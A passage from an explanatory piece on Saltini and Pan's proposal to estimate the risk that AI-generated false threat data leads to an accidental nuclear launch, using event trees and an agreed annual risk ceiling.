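For *n*, Saltini and Pan recommend *event trees*, which start from one failure and trace it through every safeguard that might stop it. Suppose AI generates false threat data once a year. If backup systems, operators and leaders each fail to catch it one time in 100, and fail independently, the result is one mistaken launch in a million years. If operators instead fail one time in ten when the backup has failed, perhaps because both rely on the same software, the rate rises to one in 100,000 years.

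Saltini and Pan suggest that states agree on a ceiling for the risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. Even the low end of the 2013 model's main interval is 2,000 times higher than that, so existing systems may be far above the ceiling without any AI. Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is closer to the break-even test. It requires estimates of *r*, *m* and *n*, but not of the total risk. They accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.
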